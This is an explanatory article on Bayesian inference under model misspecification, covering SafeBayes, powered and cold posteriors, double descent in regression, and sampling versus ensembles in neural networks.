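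With enough data the posterior recovered, but it took longer with 100 inputs than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen infer that it would never recover with infinitely many inputs. They did not prove this, although Grünwald and John Langford had earlier proved a similar failure for an artificial classification problem. For any finite number of inputs, existing theorems guarantee that the posterior eventually recovers.

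A simpler version of the experiment used polynomials of up to degree 50, with a true function that is zero everywhere. After 100 observations the averaged curve overfitted, though less severely than least squares. Without the easy points, the same method worked very well.

Switching to fitted models would not have helped, because Akaike's criterion and several forms of cross-validation also had severe problems choosing the number of inputs. Most other priors failed too. One standard prior from the regression literature worked quite well until the share of easy points increased.

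### Why the average goes wrong

An averaged forecast is wider where the regression function is less certain. At an easy point all the inputs are zero, so the forecast depends only on the intercept, which the many easy points determine precisely. At an ordinary point, uncertainty in every coefficient adds width. A model with many coefficients and a tiny noise variance therefore makes narrow forecasts at the easy points and wide ones elsewhere. This resembles the true pattern of noise, which no single parameter setting can reproduce because each has the same noise variance at every point.

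A made-up example shows how much this can help. Suppose the averaged forecast has a variance of 0.0025 at easy points and 0.1 at ordinary ones. Suppose also that its centre has an average squared error of 0.05 at ordinary points, and that noise adds another 0.05. Lower losses are better, and they can be negative because these probability densities exceed 1.

| Forecast | Squared error, all points | Expected log loss |
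|---|---|---|
| Best single setting | 0.025 | −0.43 |
| Averaged forecast | 0.05 | −0.90 |
| Typical single draw from that posterior | 0.10 | 17.7 |

The averaged forecast has twice the squared error of the best setting but a much better log loss, because it gains more at the easy points than it loses at the others. Individual sampled settings predict very badly, because each combines a wrong function with far too little noise. Bayes' rule gives more weight to models whose averaged forecasts score better, so it favours the large model even though none of that model's plausible settings predicts well.

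The average can beat the best single setting without violating the log-loss guarantee, which limits only how much worse the average can be. Grünwald and van Ommen call this *hypercompression*, because a forecast with a lower log loss can be used to store the data in fewer bits. In one run, the averaged forecasts were ahead of the best single setting by more than 30 units of log loss after about 90 observations. If the model and prior were right, a lead this large would have a probability below e⁻³⁰, or about one in ten trillion.

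The advantage disappeared at about 100 observations. By then there are around 50 ordinary points, one for each coefficient, so the coefficients are probably no longer uncertain enough to give the forecasts the extra width. This would also explain why recovery takes longer with 100 inputs. Fixing the noise variance well above 1/40 also prevented the failure, because it kept the forecasts from being very narrow anywhere.

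### Raising the likelihood to a power

The repair they propose is to weaken the influence of the data. The *generalised* or *powered* posterior is proportional to

prior × likelihood^η,

where η, the *learning rate*, is usually between 0 and 1. At η = 1 this is the ordinary posterior, and at η = 0 it is the prior. Each observation counts as a fraction η of one. For the coin with a uniform prior, the forecast after h heads in n flips becomes (ηh + 1)/(ηn + 2), so after two heads it is 3/4 at η = 1 and 2/3 at η = 1/2.

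Learning η by maximising the marginal likelihood gives values close to 1, because this criterion favours the same behaviour that causes the problem. In regression with a fixed set of 50 inputs, 1/η acts like a ridge penalty on the coefficients. Tuning this penalty by marginal likelihood gave the best results of all when the model was right, but very poor results when it was wrong.

Their algorithm, *SafeBayes*, tests each candidate η by going through the observations in order. At each step, it computes the powered posterior from the earlier observations, calculates each parameter setting's log loss on the next one, and averages those losses over the posterior. The ordinary method instead averages the forecasts before taking the logarithm. SafeBayes chooses the η with the lowest total loss.

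The change works because an average of forecasts can beat the best setting in the model, but an average of losses cannot do so in expectation. A posterior can have a low average loss only if it puts most of its weight on settings that predict well individually. In the example above, the ordinary method would compare −0.90 with −0.43 and select the large model, while SafeBayes would compare 17.7 with −0.43 and reject it.

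In the experiments with varying noise, SafeBayes usually chose an η of about 0.4 with 100 observations. It predicted far better than ordinary averaging and quickly settled on four inputs. It needed about twice as many observations as when the model was right, which is reasonable because half the observations in these experiments were uninformative. When the model was right, SafeBayes did slightly worse than ordinary averaging.

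SafeBayes can also compensate for a bad prior. With all 50 inputs included and a correct model, it predicted better than ordinary averaging when the prior variance was much larger than the spread of the true coefficients. When Grünwald and van Ommen drew the coefficients from the prior itself, ordinary averaging did at least as well as any other method, as follows from Aitchison's theorem. SafeBayes still usually chose an η of 1/2 or 1/4, which made its predictions slightly worse.

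For a normal mean with ten observations and a flat prior, ordinary averaging loses 0.048 more per new observation than a forecast that uses the true mean. With η = 0.4, the forecast has the same centre but is too wide, and this excess loss rises to 0.052.

The larger drawback is the extra computation. The main experiments tried 25 values of η, so 100 observations required 2,500 posteriors. Exact formulas made this feasible for linear regression, but most models would need to run a sampler for each one. The powered posterior also lacks some of the consistency of ordinary probability, since its joint forecast for two observations generally differs from its forecast for the first multiplied by its forecast for the second after updating on the first.

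Grünwald's original proof that SafeBayes finds the best setting assumes that the probabilities any two settings give the same observation differ by at most a fixed factor. Normal regression violates this condition. *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression* (2019) proved that powered posteriors with a suitable η concentrate around the best approximation in a family that includes linear and logistic regression, if extreme outcomes are exponentially rare. In the supplement to the journal version of their paper, Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge that no choice of η can solve the problems some wrong models cause.

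### Noisy labels in classification

How small the power must be depends on the problem. *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification* (Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2026) studies yes-or-no labels. The learner assumes that some classifier is correct, except that every label has the same unknown chance of being flipped, but the errors may actually follow any pattern.

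Their rule chooses a distribution Q over classifiers to minimise

m H(L) + λ KL(Q, prior),

where m is the number of examples and L is the average training error of a classifier drawn from Q. H(L) is the entropy in bits of a coin that lands heads with probability L, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from the prior. At λ = 1 this is Bayesian inference with a tuned noise level. Raising λ gives the data less influence, much like lowering the power to 1/λ.

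Suppose some distribution close to the prior has a true error rate of L*. Zhu and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the error rate at λ = 1 approaches 1 − 2^−H(L*) as the data accumulate. The learner can therefore end up with an error rate of 5% when L* is 1%, and 28% when L* is 10%.

No fixed λ removes the excess error in the worst case. Instead, λ must grow with the number of examples m, but more slowly than m/log m, and the best rate is roughly √m. With 10,000 examples, that means giving each one about a hundredth of its usual weight. Increasing λ in this way amounts to using a prior on the noise level that depends on the sample size, and no fixed prior on the noise level would work. This conflicts with Neal's principle that the amount of data should not affect the prior.

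These worst cases require infinitely many possible classifiers. With a finite number, the best one would eventually be clear from the training errors. The results also concern the error of a classifier drawn at random from Q, so they do not directly show how well a vote among the classifiers would do. The lower limits on the error hold for the full Bayesian posterior too, but Zhu and colleagues do not know whether a growing λ also repairs full Bayesian inference.

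### Latent positions in real networks

The regression data were artificial, and Grünwald and van Ommen left open how often such failures happen in practice. Labarthe (2026), in *Bayesian Latent Space Models for Graphs Are Misspecified*, argues that these failures are almost universal in one family of models. The models give each member of a network an unobserved position in a space, and the chance of a link between two members falls with distance.

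Labarthe proved that a mixture of such models can come closer to the truth than any single one when the real network branches out faster than the chosen space has room for, or when links do not become steadily rarer with distance. The experiments covered six real networks, including friendships in a karate club and associations between dolphins, and used flat, spherical and hyperbolic spaces. The algorithm divided the pairs of members into random blocks and predicted each block from the earlier ones, using powers from 0.1 to 1.

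The best power was below one for every real network. For the dolphin network in flat space it was 0.3, and it did not change when Labarthe varied the number of blocks, the share of pairs used at the start or the order of the pairs. Flatter posteriors also predicted links with lower squared error.

This is good evidence that the ordinary posteriors were overconfident, but weaker evidence about the cause. A power below one can also compensate for a badly chosen prior, and in regression SafeBayes often chose a power below one even when the model and prior were both right. Labarthe deliberately built the synthetic networks with a link rule the model could not match, so they do not show what power the algorithm would choose for a correct model.

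### Posteriors aimed at prediction

SafeBayes looks for the best single setting in a wrong model. If the aim is only to predict, an average of several settings may be better, and McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, propose finding the best average directly. Their starting point is that the ordinary posterior is the distribution Q that minimises

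(average over Q of the log loss of each setting) + KL(Q, prior)/n,

where the log loss is the mean over the n observations. They replace the first term with the log loss of the averaged forecast. Any other proper score can take the place of the log loss, meaning a score that is best on average when the forecast is the true distribution.

For example, suppose half the data come from a normal distribution centred on −2 and half from one centred on 2, both with variance 1. The model allows only one normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean. As data accumulate, the ordinary posterior concentrates on a mean of 0, where there are few observations, and its expected log loss approaches 3.42. The new posterior splits its weight between −2 and 2, and its expected log loss approaches 2.05, the lowest possible. Raising the likelihood to a fixed power doesn't help here, because the powered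 posterior also concentrates on 0, only more slowly.

McLatchie and colleagues prove that their posterior converges to the average that predicts best, and that it forecasts better than ordinary and powered posteriors. If the model is right, it concentrates on the true setting in the same way as the ordinary posterior. But it generally has no formula and can't easily be updated with a new observation, so they sample from it with a specially designed algorithm. The analyst must also choose a learning rate.

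With the log loss, McLatchie and colleagues' remedy favours an average that predicts much better than its components, which SafeBayes is designed to avoid. In the regression with easy points, an average chosen for its log loss could again have a poor centre. An analyst who cares about squared error would need a score that reflects it.

### Checking and enlarging the model

A Bayesian can reply that all these failures come from bad models, which the analyst should replace. Neal says a model should cover every possibility that anyone thinks at all likely, and warns against unrealistically limited assumptions such as linear functions and normal distributions. In practice, the analyst tries the model on data, looks for signs of a mistake and revises the model or prior.

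This reply is convincing for the easy points. A plot would show half the observations in exactly the same place, and Grünwald and van Ommen accept that anyone who looked at the data would probably have chosen a different model. A model with one noise variance for the points at zero and another for the rest would describe the data correctly, so extra coefficients would no longer help to imitate the varying noise.

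But the analyst has to enlarge the right part of the model. Going from 50 inputs to 100 also enlarged the model, but it made the predictions worse for longer. This qualifies Neal's advice to use as large a model as the computer can handle. Extra coefficients are safe under a good prior if the rest of the model is right, but if the noise assumption is wrong, they give the posterior more ways to compensate for that error.

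The check also has to use the right measure of error. Comparing log scores would have favoured the bad regressions, because their averaged forecasts had excellent log scores. When Grünwald and van Ommen used leave-one-out cross-validation to choose η, it worked well with squared error and very badly with log loss. A more specific warning sign is a large gap between the log loss of the averaged forecast and the average log loss of single draws. Grünwald and van Ommen proved that, under conditions stricter than those of their regression, this gap should shrink quickly if the model and prior are right.

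Their main objection to the Bayesian reply is that people often use models they know to be wrong. A spam filter based on logistic regression can work well even though nobody believes its assumptions. Making a regression model immune to this kind of failure would mean letting the noise follow any mixture of normal distributions, which they consider impractical. Lowering η is a smaller change that keeps the model and aims only for the best predictions it can give.

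Neal adds that revising a model after seeing the data risks counting the data twice. An analyst can guard against this by testing the revised model on observations not used in the revision. If the analyst needs accurate point predictions, the test should use squared error, which would also have revealed the failure in the regression experiment.

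## Whether models with more parameters than data need averaging

Engineers usually tune a neural network's weights without averaging over them, even when the network has far more weights than training examples. Many such networks predict new data well. Their success counts against the rule that the number of fitted parameters must suit the amount of data, and against Neal's view that large models are safe only with averaging. In linear regression, exact formulas show how a fitted model can have more parameters than observations and still predict sensibly.

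### Double descent

Suppose each of n observations has p inputs, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The outcome is the sum of the inputs weighted by the true coefficients β, plus noise of variance σ², and |β|² is the sum of the squared true coefficients. Least squares has a single solution when p is less than n, but when p is greater than n, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit every observation exactly, including the noise. A common choice is the set with the smallest *norm*, meaning the smallest sum of squared coefficients.

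Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, derived the expected error of this fit on new data. Leaving out the noise in the new outcomes, which no method can predict, the excess error is

σ²p/(n − p − 1) when p ≤ n − 2, and

|β|²(1 − n/p) + σ²n/(p − n − 1) when p ≥ n + 2.

It is infinite for the values of p in between. The formula for small p is the earlier one for least squares at new inputs. In the formula for large p, |β|²(1 − n/p) is the signal that the fit misses. The observations reveal the coefficients in only n of the p directions, and the smallest-norm fit sets the rest to zero. Those n directions contain n/p of |β|² on average. The remaining term, σ²n/(p − n − 1), is the error from fitting the noise.

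The case of a single observation shows why the absorbed noise shrinks as inputs are added. With one input x, the fit divides the outcome by x, so noise ε causes an error of ε/x in the coefficient. x is sometimes so close to zero that the expected squared error is infinite. With 1,000 inputs, the fit divides by the sum of 1,000 squares, which is almost never small, and the expected squared error from noise is σ²/998.

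With n = 100, σ² = 1 and |β|² = 1, the excess error is 1.02 for 50 inputs, 10 for 90, 1.51 for 200 and 1.01 for 1,000. Statisticians call this pattern *double descent*, because in many models the error also falls once before it rises. All four fits do worse than always predicting zero, which has an excess error of |β|², or 1. According to the formula, a fit with more inputs than observations beats zero only if |β|²/σ² is greater than p/(p − n − 1). That threshold is always above 1, so adding inputs can't make the fit beat zero when signal and noise are equally strong.

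Belkin and colleagues also give an example with a stronger signal, in which the extra parameters do help. The true model has 100 inputs, |β|² is 1, σ² is 1/25, and there are 40 observations. The analyst fits a random subset of the inputs, and the omitted inputs act as noise. By their formula, the excess error is 1.68 with 20 inputs, about 26 with 38, 1.53 with 60 and 0.63 with all 100. The full model has a lower error than every smaller one, including the model with no inputs, although it has more than twice as many coefficients as observations.

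This result depends on the analyst not knowing which inputs matter. If the squared coefficients fall in proportion to 1/j² and the analyst adds the inputs in that order, the best choice is about 14 inputs, with an excess error of 0.08. The old advice to fit a small model still works when the analyst has good information about which inputs to include.

Researchers knew about the peak long before it drew wide attention. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) traces it through earlier work on linear classifiers, including curves on real data that look much like the recent ones, and notes that the peak may not appear under some measures of error. *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* (2026) recounts how researchers have since found it in linear regression, kernel methods and neural networks.

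### The smallest norm as a prior

Ridge regression approaches the smallest-norm fit as its penalty goes to zero. This fit is also the posterior mean for an analyst who has a normal prior centred on zero and believes the data contain no noise. This analyst rules out every set of coefficients that does not fit every observation exactly. Among the rest, the prior density is highest where the norm is smallest, and because the posterior is normal, its mean is there too.

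The training method can restrict the model as this prior does, even when the analyst has chosen no prior and added no penalty. Gradient descent on squared error changes the coefficients at each step by a weighted sum of the observed inputs. If the coefficients start at zero, they remain such a sum, and the only exact fit of that form is the one with the smallest norm.

The peak at p = n comes from wrongly assuming that there is no noise. If σ² really is zero, the formulas give an excess error that is zero up to p = n and then rises smoothly towards |β|², with no peak.

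Now suppose the analyst uses the correct noise variance and gives each coefficient a prior variance of |β|²/p, so that the prior expects the right total signal. Let d² be the sum of squares of the inputs along one direction in the space of coefficients. Least squares has an expected error of σ²/d² in that direction, which is enormous when d is near zero, as it is for some direction when p is close to n. The posterior mean has an expected error of

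σ² / (d² + σ²p/|β|²),

which is never more than |β|²/p. Adding up the p directions gives at most |β|², the error from predicting zero. The table extends the example with 100 observations, with approximate figures for the posterior means.

| Inputs | Smallest-norm fit | Posterior mean, prior variance 1 | Posterior mean, prior variance 1/p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| 90 | 10 | 3.9 | 0.59 |
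| 100 | infinite | 4.6 | 0.62 |
| 200 | 1.51 | 1.47 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.95 |

Under the matching prior, the error has no peak. It rises steadily because the same total signal is spread over more inputs, but it stays below 1. The inputs have the same distribution in every direction, so these figures hold for any coefficients with |β|² = 1, not only on average over the prior.

The peak returns if every coefficient has a prior variance of 1, the same mistake as in the example of the 500 genes. So averaging over a posterior removes the peak only if the prior is sensible. Ridge regression can also remove it without averaging, since the posterior mean here is a ridge fit. Belkin and colleagues cite a proof by Trevor Hastie and others that the double-descent shape disappears when the ridge penalty is set optimally. In the example with 40 observations and little noise, even that penalty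 barely reduces the excess error, from 0.627 for the smallest-norm fit to 0.624 for the posterior mean.

### The argument of "Bayesian Double Descent"

Polson and Sokolov (2025), in *Bayesian Double Descent*, argue that double descent has a natural Bayesian interpretation. For each model size, they consider the expected squared error of the posterior mean, averaged over that model's prior. They define Bayesian double descent as this error falling again once there are more parameters than observations, and they attribute the fall to the prior on the parameters. They see no conflict with the Occam factor, because the marginal likelihood can favour a small model even when a large one with a suitable prior predicts well.

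Like Neal, they advise fitting the largest model available. The Savage–Dickey ratio then compares it with smaller models using little extra computation. If a smaller model fixes some parameters at particular values, and the two priors agree about the rest, the smaller model's marginal likelihood divided by the larger's equals the larger model's posterior density at those values divided by its prior density there. For the coin that landed heads six times in ten, the uniform prior has density 1 at one half and the posterior has density 2.26. The Bayes factor is therefore about 2.3 to 1 in favor of the fair coin, which matches the direct calculation.

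The paper gives weaker support for the claim about prediction. Polson and Sokolov fit polynomials of degree 1 to 50 to 20 noisy observations of a sine wave. Among the small models, degree 5 does best. The error peaks near degree 20 and falls again beyond degree 30. They conclude that an analyst can skip the search for a good degree and use a very large one. But they say that degree 50 beats degree 20, not that it beats degree 5, and they use the minimum-norm fit throughout, without a posterior. Their Bayesian example plots marginal likelihood, not prediction error, against the degree.

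Their emphasis on the prior agrees with the table above. Their definition of Bayesian double descent fits the table less well, because the posterior mean's error has no peak when it is averaged over the model's own prior. In that regression, the error could fall beyond p = n only if the larger models' priors assumed less total signal.

### Cold posteriors

Neural networks have no such formulas, so researchers must sample their weights to find out whether averaging helps. They can do this by adding random noise to gradient descent. Helias, Lindner and colleagues explain in *Lecture notes* (2026) that if this noisy training continues until the weights reach an equilibrium distribution, that distribution is the Bayesian posterior. Sampling can therefore use nearly the same steps as tuning.

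In 2020, an experiment seemed to show that sampling made predictions worse. Wenzel and Roth (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, reported with their co-authors that averaging over a carefully sampled posterior predicted systematically worse than a single network tuned by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, which uses a small random batch of examples at each step. Predictions improved a lot when they sampled from a sharpened, or *cold*, posterior proportional to

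(likelihood × prior)^(1/T),

with a temperature T well below 1. At T = 1 this is the ordinary posterior. For a coin with a uniform prior that has landed heads twice, the forecast is 3/4 at T = 1 and 0.95 at T = 0.1, and it approaches 1, the tuned forecast, as T goes to zero. The finding therefore meant that less averaging worked better. It also pointed in the opposite direction from the powered likelihoods that repair some misspecified models, which reduce the influence of the data.

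Researchers proposed several explanations:

- **Labels that are too clean.** *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2020) showed that standard priors on weights can imply surprisingly noisy labels, whereas people have usually filtered and checked the labels in image collections. In regression with normal noise, cooling to a temperature T is the same as multiplying both the noise variance and the prior variance by T, so a cold posterior is an ordinary posterior under different assumptions.
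- **Altered copies of the data.** Engineers often add shifted or mirrored versions of each training image. These are not independent observations, so the usual likelihood is wrong for them.
- **Unsuitable priors.** *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) reports that heavy-tailed priors reduced the effect.
- **Poor sampling.** The calculations only approximated the posterior, and the approximation may have been at fault.

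Pavel Izmailov and three colleagues tested these ideas with far longer sampling runs, using 512 of Google's specialised processors. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) reports that networks sampled at T = 1 predicted nearly as well as at any temperature, and that cooling could make predictions worse. It attributes the cold posterior effect largely to the altered copies. Neal notes two other results that seemed puzzling. The width of the prior had little effect, and the sampled networks predicted poorly when the test data came from a different distribution than the training data.

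Work done after the long runs found that the effect could persist even with a principled treatment of the altered copies, and the 2023 primer described it as not completely explained. *Priors Matter* (2025) tested Bayesian agents that learn to play simple games, and lower temperatures were still associated with higher scores.

The most recent comparison, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin's *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026), suggests that much depends on how one approximates the posterior. They trained networks on three image collections without adding altered copies of the images, using four families of priors and temperatures from 1 down to one ten-millionth. The choice of prior family made little difference. Lowering the temperature helped most with *mean-field* methods, which approximate the posterior by an independent normal distribution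 for each weight, but these methods predicted worst even at their best temperatures. Groups of networks trained together, with a force that pushes them apart, predicted about equally well at all temperatures and often matched or beat a single network tuned by SGD. Cheng and colleagues kept the width of each prior fixed and ran no long samplers, so their results concern quick approximations, not the exact posterior.

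### The cost of sampling

Neal's 2022 experiments give an idea of how much computation nearly exact sampling takes without a large computing centre. They used *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, which gives the weights a random push and then follows their motion for many small steps, using the gradient of the posterior density. It then accepts or rejects the new position by a rule that corrects for numerical errors. Each step needs a gradient from the training data, as a step of ordinary training does.

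One network had 17,457 parameters and learned from 3,000 molecules to predict whether a molecule triggers a biological response. The run had 4,000 iterations of 2,500 steps each, or ten million steps in total, and took 10 hours on one graphics card.

For the CIFAR-10 pictures, Neal used 45,000 training images and a network with 239,370 parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The 500 iterations took 11 days on the same kind of card. Each iteration went through the training images 200 times, for a total of 100,000 passes, whereas ordinary training typically needs a few hundred at most. Neal used a faster, inexact method for the first 300 iterations and an exact one for the last 200.

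### Ensembles of tuned networks

A simple way to average over networks is to use a *deep ensemble*, a group of networks trained from different random starting points whose predictions are averaged. Because the logarithm is concave, and without any appeal to Bayesian theory, an ensemble's log loss never exceeds the average log loss of its members, and it is lower whenever they give different probabilities to the outcome that occurs. For example, if two networks give that outcome probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, their average forecast of 0.7 has a log loss of 0.36, while their separate losses average 0.40.

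Some researchers nevertheless regard ensembles as approximate Bayesian averaging. They argue that networks that start from different points settle in separate regions of high posterior density, so a handful of them may represent the posterior better than many draws from around one peak. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) reviews this argument but notes that ordinary ensembles have no formal justification as samples from the posterior, and that nothing makes their spread match the posterior's.

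A modification called *anchoring* brings them closer by penalising each member for moving away from its own random draw from the prior, instead of away from zero. In linear regression with normal noise, this produces exact draws from the posterior if the analyst also adds fresh noise to each member's training outcomes. In neural networks, the draws are only approximate.

### Sampled networks in 2025 and 2026

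Recent methods combine the two ideas by tuning several networks and then starting a short sampling run from each. In *Position* (2026), Sommer and Rügamer argue that sampling from a tuned network now takes about as long as tuning it, and they collect comparisons with strong tuned baselines. The table gives the average log score on test data, where higher is better.

| Network and data | Weights | Tuned baseline | Sampled |
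|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 11.2 million | −0.30 (ensemble) | −0.26 |
| Vision transformer, Imagenette pictures | 22 million | −0.99 (ensemble) | −0.77 |
| Wide convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 73 million | −0.56 (one network with averaged weights) | −0.31 |
| Llama 3 language model, English text | 218 million sampled, of 8 billion | −4.20 (one network) | −4.40 |

Sampling improved the log score in the three picture tasks. Where accuracy was reported, it hardly changed, rising from 90% to 91% for the ResNet and staying at 77% for the transformer. The benefit was mainly in how much confidence the networks assigned to their answers. The language model predicted English text slightly worse after sampling but was much better at recognising unfamiliar kinds of text.

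Sommer and Rügamer advocate sampling, and they helped to develop the sampler that produced the first two rows. *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (Sommer, Diao and colleagues, 2026) describes this sampler, which uses the randomness of small training batches in place of deliberately added noise. This randomness is stronger for some weights than for others, which distorts the samples, so the sampler rescales each weight to compensate. On one ten-dimensional test distribution with correlated noise, the rescaling cut a measure of the error from 0.50 to 0.055, compared with 0.0001 for sampling with all the data. The networks in the table are therefore averaged over a distribution that only approximates the posterior. Each draw is also a complete network, so storing and using many of them takes a lot of memory and computation.

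Extra weights do not seem to cause trouble for such samplers. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple network that computes a single slope as the sum of M products of two weights. The data determine the slope but provide little information about how much each product contributes to it. As M grows, the posterior for each weight approaches its prior, and the correlation between the two weights in a product disappears. Tuning has to pick one arbitrary combination of weights, while sampling keeps the prior uncertainty about whatever the data do not determine. As in ordinary regression, the prior on the weights must still narrow as M grows. In the paper's experiments with larger networks, the log score improved little after 10 to 20 separate sampling runs.

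### Tuned networks that learn to average

A tuned network can also produce averaged forecasts directly. Researchers train a *prior-data fitted network* on a huge number of artificial data sets. For each data set, they draw the parameters of a smaller model from a prior, generate data from that model, and train the network to forecast a left-out outcome. By Aitchison's theorem, this tuning pushes the network towards the posterior predictive distribution. The analyst gives the trained network a real data set and gets a forecast in one step, without sampling.

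*How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026) compared these networks with long sampling runs on problems where the small model was itself a neural network, and the forecasts nearly matched. The protection against overfitting the real data still comes from averaging over the small model's parameters, and the large network only approximates the result of that averaging.

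The original question also applies to the large network's own weights. Hülskamp and colleagues trained several copies on separate artificial data. More data improved each copy, but the copies still disagreed on a small share of forecasts. On real data sets with 1,000 rows, an ensemble improved the log score by 1.7% to 3.1% over its average member, and sampling around each member added at most 0.42%. The pattern was similar at 10,000 rows. These gains are much smaller than those in the picture tasks, perhaps because the artificial training data are practically unlimited and leave less uncertainty around each tuned solution. An ensemble of eight full-size networks, each trained for 27.5% of the usual number of steps, performed about as well as one network trained for the full number.
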